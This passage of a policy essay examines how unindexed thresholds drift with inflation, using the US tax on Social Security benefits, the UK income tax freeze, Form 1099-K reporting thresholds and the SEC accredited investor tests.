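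In 2013, 3.1 million taxpayers paid $16.5 billion in net investment income tax. In 2021, 7.3 million paid $59.8 billion (a preliminary figure), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 3.8% Net Investment Income Tax*. Kiplinger's *More People Are Paying This Tax On Investment Income Each Year* gives about 7 million returns for 2022 and revenue $38 billion higher than in 2013, which implies roughly $54 billion, a little less than in 2021.

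Inflation explains only a small part of this growth. Prices rose about 16 percent between 2013 and 2021. If high incomes follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 2, a 16 percent rise in all incomes would increase the number of people above the threshold by about 35 percent. The number of payers actually rose by 135 percent. Real incomes also grew, and the Congressional Research Service points to higher investment income. Indexing the thresholds to prices would therefore have slowed the spread of this tax but not stopped it.

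The new payers contribute little of the revenue. In the Congressional Research Service's breakdown, about 71 percent of payers had incomes below $500,000, and together they paid 13 percent of the tax. The 0.4 percent with incomes of $10 million or more paid 36 percent. The threshold hardly matters at very high incomes, because investment income is usually smaller than the amount by which total income exceeds the threshold. Congress could exempt a large share of payers from this tax and lose only a small share of its revenue, which is not true of the tax on benefits.

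It is less clear that Congress wanted this tax to spread. Its members had spent years patching the alternative minimum tax, so they knew what inflation does to a fixed amount, but this knowledge is weaker evidence of intent than the later official statements about Social Security.

### Arguments over planned non-indexing

Supporters can argue that the fixed benefit thresholds gradually phased in a fair but unpopular change. Few people already retired in 1983 lost anything immediately, and later retirees had time to adjust. If benefits should be taxed like pensions, the original thresholds were a temporary concession that indexing would have made permanent. The 85 percent limit fits this reasoning, since actuaries estimated in 1993 that workers' own payroll taxes would cover less than 15 percent of their lifetime benefits.

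In 2025 the tax on benefits provided $57.8 billion for the Social Security trust funds, 4 percent of their income, and $41.1 billion for Medicare's hospital fund, almost 9 percent of its income. Dahl projects that Social Security's retirement fund will run out in 2032, and that benefits would then have to be 28 percent lower on average from 2033 to 2036. She expects growing revenue from the tax on benefits to make up for a slight decline in payroll taxes relative to the economy. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Taxing Social Security Benefits Is Sound Policy* adds that the tax falls more heavily on people with high incomes. Hemel's defence of unindexed taxes is much stronger for this tax than for the alternative minimum tax, because the government actually collects this money.

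The main objection is that the tax reaches more people without anyone having to vote for it. About 18 percent of beneficiaries owed tax on their benefits when Congress last changed the thresholds in 1993, and 48 percent do now. Few voters notice the increase. The Los Angeles Times' *Hazard for Boomers* observed in 2006 that the alternative minimum tax had caused an uproar while the tax on benefits got almost no attention. In Britain, by contrast, even a threshold freeze starts with an announcement that the opposition can attack.

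Congress could have made the change gradually by writing a schedule of falling thresholds into the law, just as the same Senate committee bill raised the retirement age in steps on stated dates. Instead, the pace of the tax increase depends on inflation, so the thresholds lose value fastest in the years when retirees' other costs are also rising fastest. There is a good case for taxing benefits the way pensions are taxed, but it supports a published schedule at least as well as it supports a fixed threshold.

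Several bills in the current Congress would abolish the tax or raise its thresholds. The TRUST Act would double the first thresholds to $50,000 and $64,000 and index them from then on. Even the doubled amounts would have only about two-thirds of the real value of the thresholds Congress chose in 1983.

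## Frozen tax thresholds in the United Kingdom

By law, the main UK income tax thresholds rise with prices every year unless Parliament decides otherwise. Freezing them therefore takes a decision, whereas the US tax on Social Security benefits spreads to more people as long as Congress does nothing. Since 2021, governments of both main parties have decided to freeze the UK thresholds, and under current law they will not rise again until April 2031.

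### How indexing became the default

The rule dates from 1977, when an amendment to the Finance Bill, which puts each year's Budget into law, tied income tax allowances to inflation. Jeff Rooker and Audrey Wise, both Labour backbenchers, proposed it in defiance of their own government. Joel Barnett, a Treasury minister, argued against indexing in a debate recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record, as *Alteration of personal reliefs*. He said that raising an allowance was very costly because it could not help only the lowest paid, and that supporters of indexing had not made clear where they would stop.

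Governments also raised the allowances before 1977, as an MP recalled in 1981 in Hansard's *Personal reliefs*, but they chose the amount themselves. In 1975 the single person's allowance rose by about 8 percent while prices rose by about 24 percent. After the 1977 amendment, a minister who wanted to raise the allowances by less than inflation needed Parliament's agreement.

From the start, governments could set aside an indexed increase by bringing an order before Parliament. The 1977 rule allowed this, and so did the government's 1980 proposal to extend indexing beyond the ordinary personal allowances, in a clause containing the words "Unless Parliament otherwise determines" (Hansard, 1980). In recent years governments have instead written the frozen amounts into Finance Acts.

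Backbenchers would now find it much harder to repeat what Rooker and Wise did. In December 2025 the Conservative MP David Davis complained that governments since 2017 had left out the opening resolution that used to allow unrestricted amendments to the Finance Bill (Hansard, 2025).

### From four years to nine

The freeze covers the personal allowance of £12,570, below which people pay no income tax, and the higher-rate threshold of £50,270, above which the rate rises from 20 to 40 percent. (Scotland sets its own rates and bands for earnings.) Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative chancellor, announced the freeze in March 2021 to restore the public finances after the pandemic, according to NotLtd's *Fiscal drag to push 8.3 million more Britons into higher tax brackets*. It was to run for four tax years, ending in April 2026, but the Conservatives later extended it to April 2028.

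In October 2024 Rachel Reeves, Labour's first chancellor after that year's election, told MPs that extending the freeze again "would hurt working people" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *UK's Labour Swore It Wouldn't Tax Workers*, 2026). In November 2025 she extended it by three years. Her successor, John Healey, kept the freeze in his Budget of October 2026. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the official forecast published with that Budget, assumes that the thresholds will rise with consumer prices again from April 2031, when the freeze, originally set for four years, will have lasted nine.

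### How many people it reaches

According to official estimates in IBTimes UK's *Income Tax Warning*, indexing to prices would have raised the personal allowance by £4,900 and the higher-rate threshold by £20,100 by 2030–31. The freeze reduces the real value of both by about 28 percent. Cutting the allowance to about £9,000 at once in 2021 would have reduced its real value by the same proportion, but a chancellor probably would not have tried it.

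In November 2025, the official forecasters estimated that the freeze would bring 5.2 million more people into income tax by 2030–31, as Partington (2025) reported in *Autumn Budget 2025*. Another 4.8 million would move into the higher rate, and 600,000 into the additional rate of 45 percent, which now starts at £125,140. *Personal tax and benefits* (2025), a presentation by the independent Institute for Fiscal Studies, shows that about 700,000 of the new taxpayers and 1 million of the new higher-rate payers come after 2027–28, when the thresholds would have started rising again without Reeves's extension.

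The higher rate used to apply to a fairly small group. In 2021–22, 15 percent of taxpayers paid the higher or additional rate, and 24 percent are forecast to do so in 2030–31.

By March 2026, the forecast had grown to 44.6 million income taxpayers by the end of the decade, 6.1 million more than if thresholds had been indexed, and £67 billion a year in revenue from the freeze, according to GB News' *Rachel Reeves's stealth tax raid on working people*.

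The freeze also affects how much people work, because it puts more of them on higher marginal tax rates. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that by 2030–31 the freeze could reduce the labour supply by the equivalent of 215,000 people working average hours.

### Why inflation multiplied the yield

When Parliament approves a freeze, it fixes the thresholds in pounds but not how much tax the freeze will raise. That amount depends on the gap between the frozen thresholds and what they would have been with indexing, and the gap grows with inflation.

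If prices had risen by 2 percent a year, the Bank of England's target, over the four years that Sunak's freeze was meant to cover, an indexed personal allowance would have reached about £13,610 by 2025–26, roughly £1,040 above the frozen one. Prices rose much faster. *Follow the numbers frozen personal tax thresholds*, published by the chartered accountants' professional body, ICAEW, gives the official estimate of the indexed allowance for that year as £15,480, which is £2,910 above the frozen one. The gap was therefore 2.8 times as large as it would have been with inflation on target, and the multiple for the higher-rate threshold is almost the same.

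*Evaluating the impact of frozen tax thresholds*, by the TaxPayers' Alliance, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, says that high inflation almost tripled the revenue originally expected from the freeze, to an estimated £26.8 billion in 2025–26. MPs who supported the freeze in 2021 were in effect supporting a tax rise about a third that size.

The yield from the 2025 extension is similarly uncertain. The Institute for Fiscal Studies puts the expected yield at £13 billion by 2030–31. Based on past errors in inflation forecasts, it estimates about a one-in-four chance that the extension will raise more than £21 billion, and about the same chance that it will raise less than £8 billion.

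Inflation raises more tax revenue when thresholds are frozen. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) attributes about £14 billion of the extra revenue in that Budget's forecast to higher inflation combined with frozen thresholds. It calls this "fiscal drag in full force", using the usual British name for bracket creep. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility, an extra percentage point on both earnings and prices now brings in £7 billion a year in income tax and National Insurance, a separate tax on earnings. It would bring in about £4.5 billion if thresholds were indexed.

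This matters again because energy prices rose sharply in 2026. The forecast for inflation in 2027 rose from 2 percent in March to 3½ percent in October. Average real earnings are forecast not to grow that year, yet workers will pay a larger share of their income in tax.

### A worker and a pensioner

The table shows income tax only, for a hypothetical English worker who earned £45,000 in 2021–22 and whose pay rose by 23 percent, in line with prices, by 2025–26. Its last column uses the official estimates of the indexed thresholds.

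| | 2021–22 | 2025–26, frozen | 2025–26, indexed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £45,000 | £55,350 | £55,350 |
| Personal allowance | £12,570 | £12,570 | £15,480 |
| Higher-rate threshold | £50,270 | £50,270 | £62,080 |
| Income tax | £6,486 | £9,572 | £7,974 |
| Marginal rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Average rate | 14.4% | 17.3% | 14.4% |

The freeze costs this worker £1,598 a year. The lower allowance accounts for £582 of that, and the other £1,016 comes from paying 40 percent instead of 20 on the last £5,080 of pay. For Tatom's American family, moving into a new bracket explained only a small part of the extra tax, because the US schedule had many small steps. The British schedule has a single large step, so the extra tax depends heavily on which side of it someone's pay falls.

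People on low pay lose through the frozen personal allowance alone. In April 2027, the minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over will rise from £12.71 to £13.21 an hour, according to The Week's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Someone working 37.5 hours a week all year will earn about 3.9 percent more but pay 8 percent more income tax, because the whole pay rise is taxable.

The freeze affects pensioners because the state pension keeps rising toward the fixed personal allowance. Under the triple lock, the pension rises each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. The full new state pension was £230.25 a week in 2025–26, or about £11,970 a year. Even two increases of 2.5 percent would take it just past the £12,570 allowance in 2027–28, so people with no other income would owe tax. The Independent's *One million more pensioners to pay income tax in 'shock stealth grab'*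 (2026) reported a forecast that the freeze would bring up to a million more pensioners into income tax by 2030–31.

Politicians of both parties moved to protect pensioners from the freeze. In 2024 the Conservatives proposed to index the personal allowance for pensioners only. ConservativeHome's *It is absurd to protect pensioners personal allowance from inflation* (2024) attacked this as unfair to workers. Healey's 2026 Budget shields pensioners from income tax if their income does not exceed the full new state pension, according to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026). Low-paid workers got no similar relief, although many also pay tax only because of the freeze.

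### Thresholds with no indexing to suspend

Several other British thresholds are not routinely adjusted, so their real value falls even when no government announces a freeze. People lose £1 of their personal allowance for every £2 they earn above £100,000, until none is left at £125,140. An extra £100 of pay in that range adds £150 to taxable income, which means £60 more tax at the 40 percent rate. The £100,000 threshold has not changed since this rule took effect in 2010, while prices have risen by more than half.

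Working parents also lose a government offer of free childcare when one of them earns more than £100,000. The Office for Budget Responsibility thinks some people may have cut their hours to stay eligible.

The child benefit charge takes back some or all of a family's child benefit when one parent has a high income. The income threshold was £50,000 when the charge began in 2013. The government first raised it in 2024, to £60,000, a 20 percent increase, although prices had risen by more than a third. Such a long wait is typical of thresholds that rise only when a minister finds the money.

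Parliament keeps creating more unindexed thresholds. The Finance Bill that followed the November 2025 Budget included a charge that takes back the winter fuel payment, a benefit for pensioners, from people with incomes above £35,000. Hansard's *Finance (No. 2) Bill (Third sitting)* includes an amendment that would require the Treasury to raise that figure every year in line with consumer prices. Without such a clause, a future government could make more people pay the charge without announcing anything, by leaving the threshold unchanged as incomes rise.

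### Is it a stealth tax?

Critics call the freeze a stealth tax because it raises more money while tax rates stay the same. *IF Budget Response*, from the Intergenerational Foundation, a group that campaigns for younger people, uses the phrase and says the freeze drags "low- and middle-income workers into higher tax bands". Labour promised in 2024 not to increase taxes on working people, and its ministers stress that they have not raised the rates of income tax, National Insurance or VAT.

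The government froze the thresholds openly. Chancellors announced the freeze and its extensions, forecasters published revenue estimates, and Parliament had to legislate. Reeves admitted in a Sky News interview, reposted by Newsio, that working people would "pay a bit more". The public noticed too, and about 250,000 people signed a petition to raise the allowance to £20,000, according to Hansard's *Income Tax*. MPs debated the petition, and the increase was estimated to cost more than £60 billion.

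"Stealth" is a poor description of how the freeze began, but the critics are right that taxpayers find it hard to see how much they are paying. A payslip doesn't show what the tax would have been with a £15,480 allowance. Once a multi-year freeze is law, it continues without another vote. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites the consumer group Which?, Healey did not mention income tax thresholds in his 2026 Budget speech. Nobody voted for the near-tripling of the yield, so "stealth" is a fair description of how large the freeze became.

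The Treasury defends the freeze as fair by saying that the 2025 Budget as a whole puts a heavier burden on the richest tenth than on any other group, according to GB News' *Rachel Reeves's stealth tax raid set to hammer middle earners*. That analysis includes other measures, such as a tax on expensive homes, so it doesn't show who pays for the freeze. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that extending the freeze would cost a basic-rate taxpayer £220 a year and a higher-rate taxpayer £600. Most basic-rate taxpayers lose the same £220 whether they earn £20,000 or £45,000, so those on lower incomes lose a larger share of their income.

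### When governments suspend indexing

The British record supports Hemel's description of indexing as a default that a legislature can override. The 1977 clause is still law, but it has not prevented the longest freeze since it passed. Each time the freeze neared an end date, the planned threshold increase appeared in the official forecast as revenue the government would lose. High inflation in 2022 and 2023 was the best argument for ending the freeze early, but it also made doing so much more expensive.

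Governments also suspend indexing when doing so loses them money. Fuel duty, the tax on petrol and diesel, is a fixed number of pence per litre, and official policy has long been to raise it each year with the retail prices index, an older measure of inflation. Governments have not raised it since 2011, and in 2022 they cut it by 5 pence. The cut was supposed to be temporary, but they have delayed reversing it five times. The Office for Budget Responsibility puts the cumulative cost at £139 billion by 2027–28. Ministers most likely accepted this loss because drivers see the price of fuel every time they fill up, whereas far fewer people know what their personal allowance would have been if it had been indexed.

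The default still makes a difference. Because the law says the thresholds should rise, official forecasters can count a freeze as a tax increase and publish its cost, which gives opponents a figure to criticise. US forecasts treat the fixed thresholds for Social Security benefits as existing law, so the growth in that tax never appears as a new measure. But the British default does not undo the effects of a freeze once it ends. When indexing resumes in April 2031, the thresholds will rise from £12,570 and £50,270, and only another decision by Parliament could restore the value they have lost.

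## The $600 payment report and Form 1099-K

In March 2021 Congress told payment platforms such as PayPal and eBay to report anyone who received more than $600 a year for goods or services, down from $20,000. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) postponed enforcement three times, and Congress repealed the change in July 2025. The same 2025 law raised a separate $600 threshold, for payments by ordinary businesses. Congress had not changed that threshold since 1954, and inflation had cut its real value by more than nine-tenths. Both thresholds belong to one reporting system, so they allow a fairly close comparison between a cut Congress made openly and a gradual one caused by inflation.

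### Matching payments to tax returns

Americans work out their own income tax, and the IRS checks their figures against information returns. On these forms, a third party such as an employer, client or bank reports what it paid someone, and the payee gets a copy. The IRS received more than 5.4 billion information returns in 2022, according to GAO's *IRS Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare for New Information Reporting* (2024).

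If a magazine pays a freelance illustrator $5,000 over a year, it sends the IRS a form with her name, taxpayer number and the amount. If her tax return shows only $3,000, a computer can find the mismatch. The IRS runs some checks before it pays refunds, but many forms arrive after refunds have started, so it compares the figures again later in a separate programme. In fiscal 2023 the IRS closed more than a million cases under that programme, worth about $6.6 billion. It also uses the forms to bill people who should have filed a tax return and didn't.

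IRS research suggests that third-party reporting greatly improves compliance. People misreport as little as 1 percent of income that third parties report, compared with 55 percent of income with little or no reporting. Reporting alone doesn't explain the whole difference because, as ABC 17 News notes, the 1 percent figure describes income such as wages, from which employers also withhold tax. The illustrator's client reports her pay but withholds nothing, so the misreporting rate for income like hers probably falls between the two figures.

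GAO's literature review includes one study of Form 1099-K itself, the form that platforms file. After the form was introduced, partnerships reported noticeably higher receipts and sole proprietors reported modestly higher receipts, while ordinary corporations showed no increase. These effects are much smaller than the gap between 1 and 55 percent would suggest. They are also effects on receipts rather than tax, and a business that reports more receipts can also claim more expenses.

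### A figure from 1954

A business that paid a contractor $600 or more in a year had to file a report. Covington's *House Reconciliation Bill Would Increase Thresholds for Reporting Obligations* (2025) explains that the figure originally matched the personal exemption in the 1954 tax code, and that $600 then would be about $7,000 in 2025. Matching the exemption made some sense, because a person with no other income would owe nothing on less than $600. Congress later raised the exemption and indexed it from 1985, but left the reporting threshold at $600. The exemption had reached $4,050 by 2017, the last year before Congress suspended it.

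The first threshold, set in 1917, was $800, and Congress raised and lowered it in the 1930s and 1940s, according to podcast notes by Dinesen. Congress then left it at $600 for seven decades. The IRS had no power to change it, Dinesen adds, so only Congress could. Treasury, by contrast, could have raised the threshold for banks' cash reports at any time.

The low threshold caused small businesses some trouble. The Above the Law column *The Form 1099s Minimum $600 Reporting Requirement Is Almost 70 Years Old* (2021) describes auditors who refused to accept a payment as a business expense unless the business could prove it had filed the form. The columnist thought a higher threshold would spare new businesses such disputes, but feared that one set too high would drive transactions underground.

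The 2025 Act raised the threshold to $2,000 for payments from 2026, with inflation adjustments from 2027, as Mondaq's *Tax Bill Changes 1099 Reporting Thresholds* reports. The new threshold is less than a third of the 1954 threshold in today's dollars, so the Act prevents further erosion but leaves most of the past erosion in place.

The adjustment uses the same price index as the tax brackets and rounds the increase to the nearest $100, according to the text reproduced in Athena Tax's *Information at source*. With inflation at 2 percent, the calculated increase for 2027 is $40, which rounds to zero. The increase for 2028 is about $81, which rounds to $100 and raises the threshold to $2,100. As with the standard deduction, losses from rounding do not build up.

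### The cut of 2021

Platforms had a much higher threshold. Until 2021, they had to report a payee only if that person received more than $20,000 in payments and had more than 200 transactions. Someone who sold a single $25,000 boat got no form, and neither did a driver who earned $18,000 from 2,000 rides.

The test left out much of the gig economy. In 2020 GAO reported that many platform workers earned less than $20,000, on average, from a single company. It recommended that the IRS determine which thresholds would suit payment reporting. The IRS declined, citing more urgent work.

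In the American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law, Congress then chose $600, the threshold for other business payments, and dropped the transaction count. Congress's tax staff expected the change to raise $8.4 billion in the first ten years. The Act also made clear that platforms should report only payments for goods and services, according to Covington's *American Rescue Plan Act Clarifies Scope of Form 1099-K Reporting* (2021). This excludes personal payments, such as a friend repaying half of a dinner bill.

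The IRS at first badly underestimated how many Forms 1099-K the $600 threshold would produce. *New IRS Data Still Vastly Underestimates the Increasing 1099-K Burden on Taxpayers* (National Taxpayers Union Foundation, 2023) pointed out that the IRS received 11.1 million forms in 2021 and 13 million in 2022, and projected only 16 million for 2024. By late 2023 the IRS expected about 44 million, some 30 million more than under the old threshold.

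Dividing the revenue estimate by the number of extra forms gives roughly $28 of tax per form. The two estimates come from different agencies and years, so this figure shows only the rough scale. Still, it is a small sum to weigh against the work each form creates for the platform, the IRS and a recipient who may need an accountant to explain it.

### Three postponements

The Act applied to payments from the start of 2022. That December, weeks before the first forms were due, the IRS announced a delay. It announced a second delay in November 2023 and said it planned a $5,000 threshold for 2024. In November 2024 it confirmed that figure and scheduled the further reductions to $600, according to PwC's *Transition period for minimum threshold for Form 1099K reporting* (2024).

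| Payments made in | Threshold in the 2021 Act | What the IRS announced | Threshold after the 2025 repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $600 | Old test (December 2022) | $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2023 | $600 | Old test (November 2023) | $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2024 | $600 | $5,000 (November 2024) | $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2025 | $600 | $2,500 | $20,000 and 200 transactions |
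| 2026 onwards | $600 | $600 | $20,000 and 200 transactions |

The first three announcements in the table came near the end of the year they covered, so platforms and sellers spent most of each year preparing for a threshold that did not apply. Because the 2022 notice came so late, the IRS knew that some platforms might still send forms under the lower threshold. One organization told GAO that last-minute changes undermined taxpayers' confidence in the system, though others welcomed the extra time.

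GAO found no record of how the IRS chose $5,000 or whether it considered other figures. Officials had not estimated how many people each possible threshold would affect. Some platforms had told them that a $5,000 threshold would capture about 97 percent of reportable payments, but supplied no data to support this. If the claim is right, lowering the threshold from $5,000 to $600 would have added many forms but very little in reported payments. The IRS should have checked the claim, because the platforms had an obvious interest in making it.

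The legal basis for the delays is also thin. The IRS relied on its commissioner's general power to administer the tax laws and compared the delays with earlier ones under the Affordable Care Act, but it gave GAO no written legal analysis. The IRS had no power to raise the 1954 threshold, yet it kept the 2021 threshold from taking effect for as long as it was law.

### Sellers who owed nothing

Form 1099-K shows the gross amount a seller received. The platform does not know what the seller paid for the item, and the seller owes tax only on a profit. A woman who bought a sofa for $1,200 and sells it for $700 owes no tax, but under the $600 threshold the IRS would have received a form showing $700. The gross amount also includes any fees the platform kept, so people with taxable sales can overstate their income by copying it onto their tax return.

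The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Congress Needs to Act to Provide Relief to Taxpayers and the IRS* (2022) gives the example of students who sell their textbooks. They almost never make a profit but could easily receive more than $600. The paper warns that the forms would mislead such people into paying tax they do not owe, and would create work for an IRS that already had 24 million unprocessed returns.

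The seller of the sofa might also make the opposite mistake and report a business loss of $500, which the law does not allow because she was not running a business. The Congressional Research Service's *Payment Settlement Entities and IRS Reporting Requirements* discusses a similar case and notes that finding and correcting such returns would take IRS staff time and could delay their processing. The IRS found that its guidance did not explain how to report these losses. It planned a simpler entry on the main tax form, but recognized that some people might use it to hide taxable sales.

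Politicians emphasized such cases. In *Democrats' IRS 1099-K Surveillance Scheme Will Result in a New Year's Nightmare* (November 2023), the Republican majority on the House Ways and Means Committee defended people who mow lawns or sell concert tickets and used couches. The couch is a good example, but people who mow lawns for money generally have taxable income, and so do people who resell tickets at a profit. The majority had better support for its claim that the IRS had no plan for the new data. GAO had found the same a month earlier, and the IRS then agreed to make a plan.

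### Why a reporting threshold might stay fixed

Bograd and Rosenthal, in *Backsliding on Information Returns Undermines Our Tax System*, defended the uniform $600 threshold in 2023, when House Republicans proposed raising it. They argue that wage earners can hardly hide income, because employers report their wages and withhold tax, and that contractors doing similar work should not be able to either. They also note that gig workers who don't declare their income can lose Social Security credits and refundable tax credits, which many low-paid workers depend on. They are less convincing on casual sellers. They write that platforms need not report the occasional sale of a used item, yet the IRS was drafting instructions for people whose forms would include such sales.

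They also argue that reporting thresholds should not rise with prices at all, since software has made the forms much cheaper to file. TaxConnections' *Some Tax Figures Should Not Be Adjusted For Inflation* agrees. It distinguishes reporting thresholds from tax brackets because bracket creep adds to what people owe, while an unindexed reporting threshold only makes it harder to avoid tax they already owe.

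A simple formula helps to test this argument. A form is worth filing if the extra tax it brings in exceeds its cost, so the lowest sensible threshold is

T = c / (u × r)

where c is the full cost of one form to everyone involved, u is the share of the payment that is taxable and that the payee would declare only because of the form, and r is the tax rate. With a cost of $20, a tax rate of 20 percent and half of the payment at stake, T is $200. If only 5 percent is at stake, T is $2,000. Prices affect the result only through c. If better software holds the cost of a form at $20 while everything else becomes more expensive, the threshold should stay fixed, as Bograd and Rosenthal argue.

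For the seller of the sofa, though, u is zero, so no threshold makes her form worthwhile. The dispute over Form 1099-K was therefore largely about which payees to include, and a single dollar amount is a poor way to tell a driver from someone clearing out a garage. Bograd and Rosenthal sensibly suggest a higher threshold for people who sell goods and the low one for people who sell only services, but Congress did not adopt this compromise.

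Both the 2021 cut in the threshold and the 2025 increases were expected to have modest effects on federal revenue. The cut was expected to raise $8.4 billion, or less than $1 billion a year. ABC 17 News reports an official estimate that the two increases in 2025 will together cost about $13 billion over ten years. By comparison, the IRS estimated the tax gap, the tax that people owe but do not pay on time, at $696 billion for 2022, of which $539 billion came from underreported income.

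### An open cut and a slow one

Congress cut the platform threshold by 97 percent in one vote, which led to three postponements and a repeal within four years and four months. Inflation cut the real value of the business threshold by more than 90 percent from 1954 to 2025. Congress left that loss uncorrected for those 71 years, although people complained and a 2023 bill would have raised the threshold.

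Visibility probably explains much of the difference. People affected by the 2021 Act could point to one law, the party that passed it and a forecast of 30 million new forms. Under the older threshold, a customer had to file one more form when inflation pushed the price of a small job from $580 to $610, and there was no one in particular to blame for it.

The two cases also differ in other ways. The 2021 Act reached people who did not think they were in business, while the older rule applied to businesses that already kept accounts. Platforms also faced a large new cost all at once and took their objections to the IRS, which fits Galvin and Hacker's view that pressure to change a policy usually comes from organised groups. A sudden cut in the threshold might have survived if it had affected only scattered small firms.

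The fight over platforms may have led Congress to raise the older threshold, which it had left at $600 since 1954. The House plan of 2023 proposed raising both thresholds, and the Act of 2025 did so, reversing the unpopular cut to the platform threshold.

### The restored threshold

The repeal applies retroactively, as if the 2021 cut had never happened. A platform again has to report only people who receive more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions. IRS (2025) guidance confirmed this in October 2025. A driver who earns $15,000 through a platform may again get no form, while a contractor paid the same amount directly by a business gets one.

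The restored $20,000 threshold does not appear to be indexed. Congress brought back the earlier exception, which used a fixed amount, and the matching bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) restored both numbers without an inflation clause. However, the next section of the Act indexes the $2,000 threshold for business payments. Prices have risen by more than 40 percent since the early 2010s, when the platform test was new, so $20,000 is now worth about what $14,000 was then.

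Drift will affect casual sellers less than platform workers, because the second condition is a count of transactions, which inflation does not erode. A household that sells 20 used items a year will stay below 200 transactions whatever the prices, but a full-time driver passes 200 rides within weeks, and then only the $20,000 limit can prevent a report.

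## Accredited investor tests, where drift loosens the rule

A company that sells securities to the American public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about its finances. It can skip registration if it sells only to people the law presumes can look after themselves. Since 1982 the SEC has identified these "accredited investors" mainly by an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million. It has never raised either amount, and the share of households that qualify has grown about tenfold. Drift has therefore taken a protection away from these households, rather than giving them more forms to file or more tax to pay as in the earlier cases, and most of them have probably never noticed.

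### A number in place of a judgement

The Securities Act of 1933 exempts sales that do not involve a "public offering", but does not define the term. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the exemption depends on whether the buyers can fend for themselves. That test was hard to apply, and companies had no SEC rule on how to apply it until 1974, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A dollar threshold is much easier to apply, because a seller can check a buyer's income far more reliably than the buyer's judgement.

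Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) quotes the SEC as saying that the definition should pick out people with enough "financial sophistication and ability to sustain the risk of loss". Money is decent evidence that someone can afford a loss but weaker evidence that they understand the investment, and much of the argument over the thresholds comes from this mismatch.

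Most private sales take place under Rule 506 of the SEC's Regulation D. One version of the rule bans advertising and allows a few non-accredited buyers if they know enough about finance. The other allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited. SEC staff estimated that only about 27,900 of the 9.6 million investors in Regulation D offerings begun between 2009 and 2022 were not accredited. Companies and funds raised $19.8 trillion this way, 86 percent of it for private funds rather than operating businesses.

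In 1988 the SEC added a joint income test of $300,000 for couples (Guarcini and Levin, 2024, *Review of the Accredited Investor Definition Under Dodd-Frank*). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed after the financial crisis, excluded an investor's main home from net worth, and the SEC amended its rule to match in 2011. This made the net worth test harder to pass, though the threshold stayed at $1 million. In 2020 the SEC began to admit holders of any of three securities licences, whatever their income.

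### From 1.8 percent to 18.5 percent

Dodd-Frank also requires a review of the definition every four years. The latest, the SEC staff's *Review of the “Accredited Investor” Definition under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2023), estimates that 1.51 million households, or 1.8 percent, qualified in 1983 and 24.3 million, or 18.5 percent, in 2022. If the thresholds had been adjusted for inflation, 8.5 million households, or 6.51 percent, would have qualified in 2022, according to the law blog Cooley PubCo (2023).

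Staff attributed the increase largely to the lack of indexing. That is fair in percentage points, since indexing the thresholds would have removed 12 of the 16.7 points. But even with indexing, coverage would have more than tripled, from 1.8 to 6.51 percent, because high incomes and large fortunes grew faster than prices. Without indexing, coverage reached 18.5 percent, nearly three times the indexed figure.

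The estimates come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a national survey of household wealth, because the SEC has no count of the individuals who qualify. The survey doesn't reliably show who in a household earns what, so four people earning $75,000 each can look like one person earning $300,000, although none of them qualifies alone. It also covers only one year of income, while the rule requires two past years and a reasonable expectation of a third.

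Carman, Chin and colleagues avoided these problems in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (2025) by surveying 6,392 individuals directly in January 2024 for the SEC's investor advocate. The table shows their results alongside the staff estimates and includes the indexed thresholds from ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023).

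| Test | Threshold | Indexed to 2022 | Households, 2022 | Individuals, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's income | $200,000 | $607,568 | 13.8% | 2.8% |
| Joint income | $300,000 | $911,352 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Net worth | $1 million | $3,037,840 | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| Professional licence | none | none | not counted | 1.7% |
| Any of these | | | 18.5% | 12.6% |

The gap is widest for personal income, where the household method is weakest, so 18.5 percent is probably too high as a share of people. But respondents to the direct survey may forget some of their assets when asked for a single net worth figure. The estimated growth since 1983 is more reliable than the estimated level, because a method that overstates the share in both years distorts the comparison less.

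One of the indexed amounts, $911,352, also looks wrong because it is adjusted for inflation since 1982, but the test began in 1988. Adjusting from 1988 gives about $740,000, so the 6.51 percent figure may be slightly too low.

The law firm Dorsey (2023) explains that staff used the Consumer Price Index to project that about 31 percent of households would qualify by 2032 if the thresholds don't change. Nearly half would qualify within 20 years, according to Financial Planning's *Once-exclusive 'accredited investor' tag on track to apply to half*.

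### Duties and permissions

A duty threshold makes people above a number do something, such as file a report or pay a tax. A permission threshold lets people above a number do something the law forbids everyone else to do. Growth pushes more people over both kinds of threshold, which makes a duty rule stricter than intended and a permission rule looser.

The accredited investor test uses a household's wealth to determine whether the company selling to it has to register. Drift therefore loosens the registration duty on companies by reclassifying more of their customers as accredited.

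A hypothetical retired couple with $1.1 million in retirement accounts and an income of $70,000 is accredited. Their savings are worth about $362,000 in 1982 dollars, little more than a third of what the net worth test required then. In 1982, a similar couple would more often have had a lifelong pension invested by an employer's fund managers. SEC staff cite this change as a reason for concern, since many people now manage their own retirement money with little experience. In Carman and colleagues' survey, excluding retirement accounts from net worth would reduce the accredited share of individuals from 12.6 to 9.4 percent.

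The couple can also lose other protections by being accredited. Since January 2026, guidelines from the state securities regulators have capped a non-accredited investor's total holding in unlisted property funds and similar products at 10 percent of liquid net worth, according to PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors. The cap doesn't apply to the couple because they are accredited.

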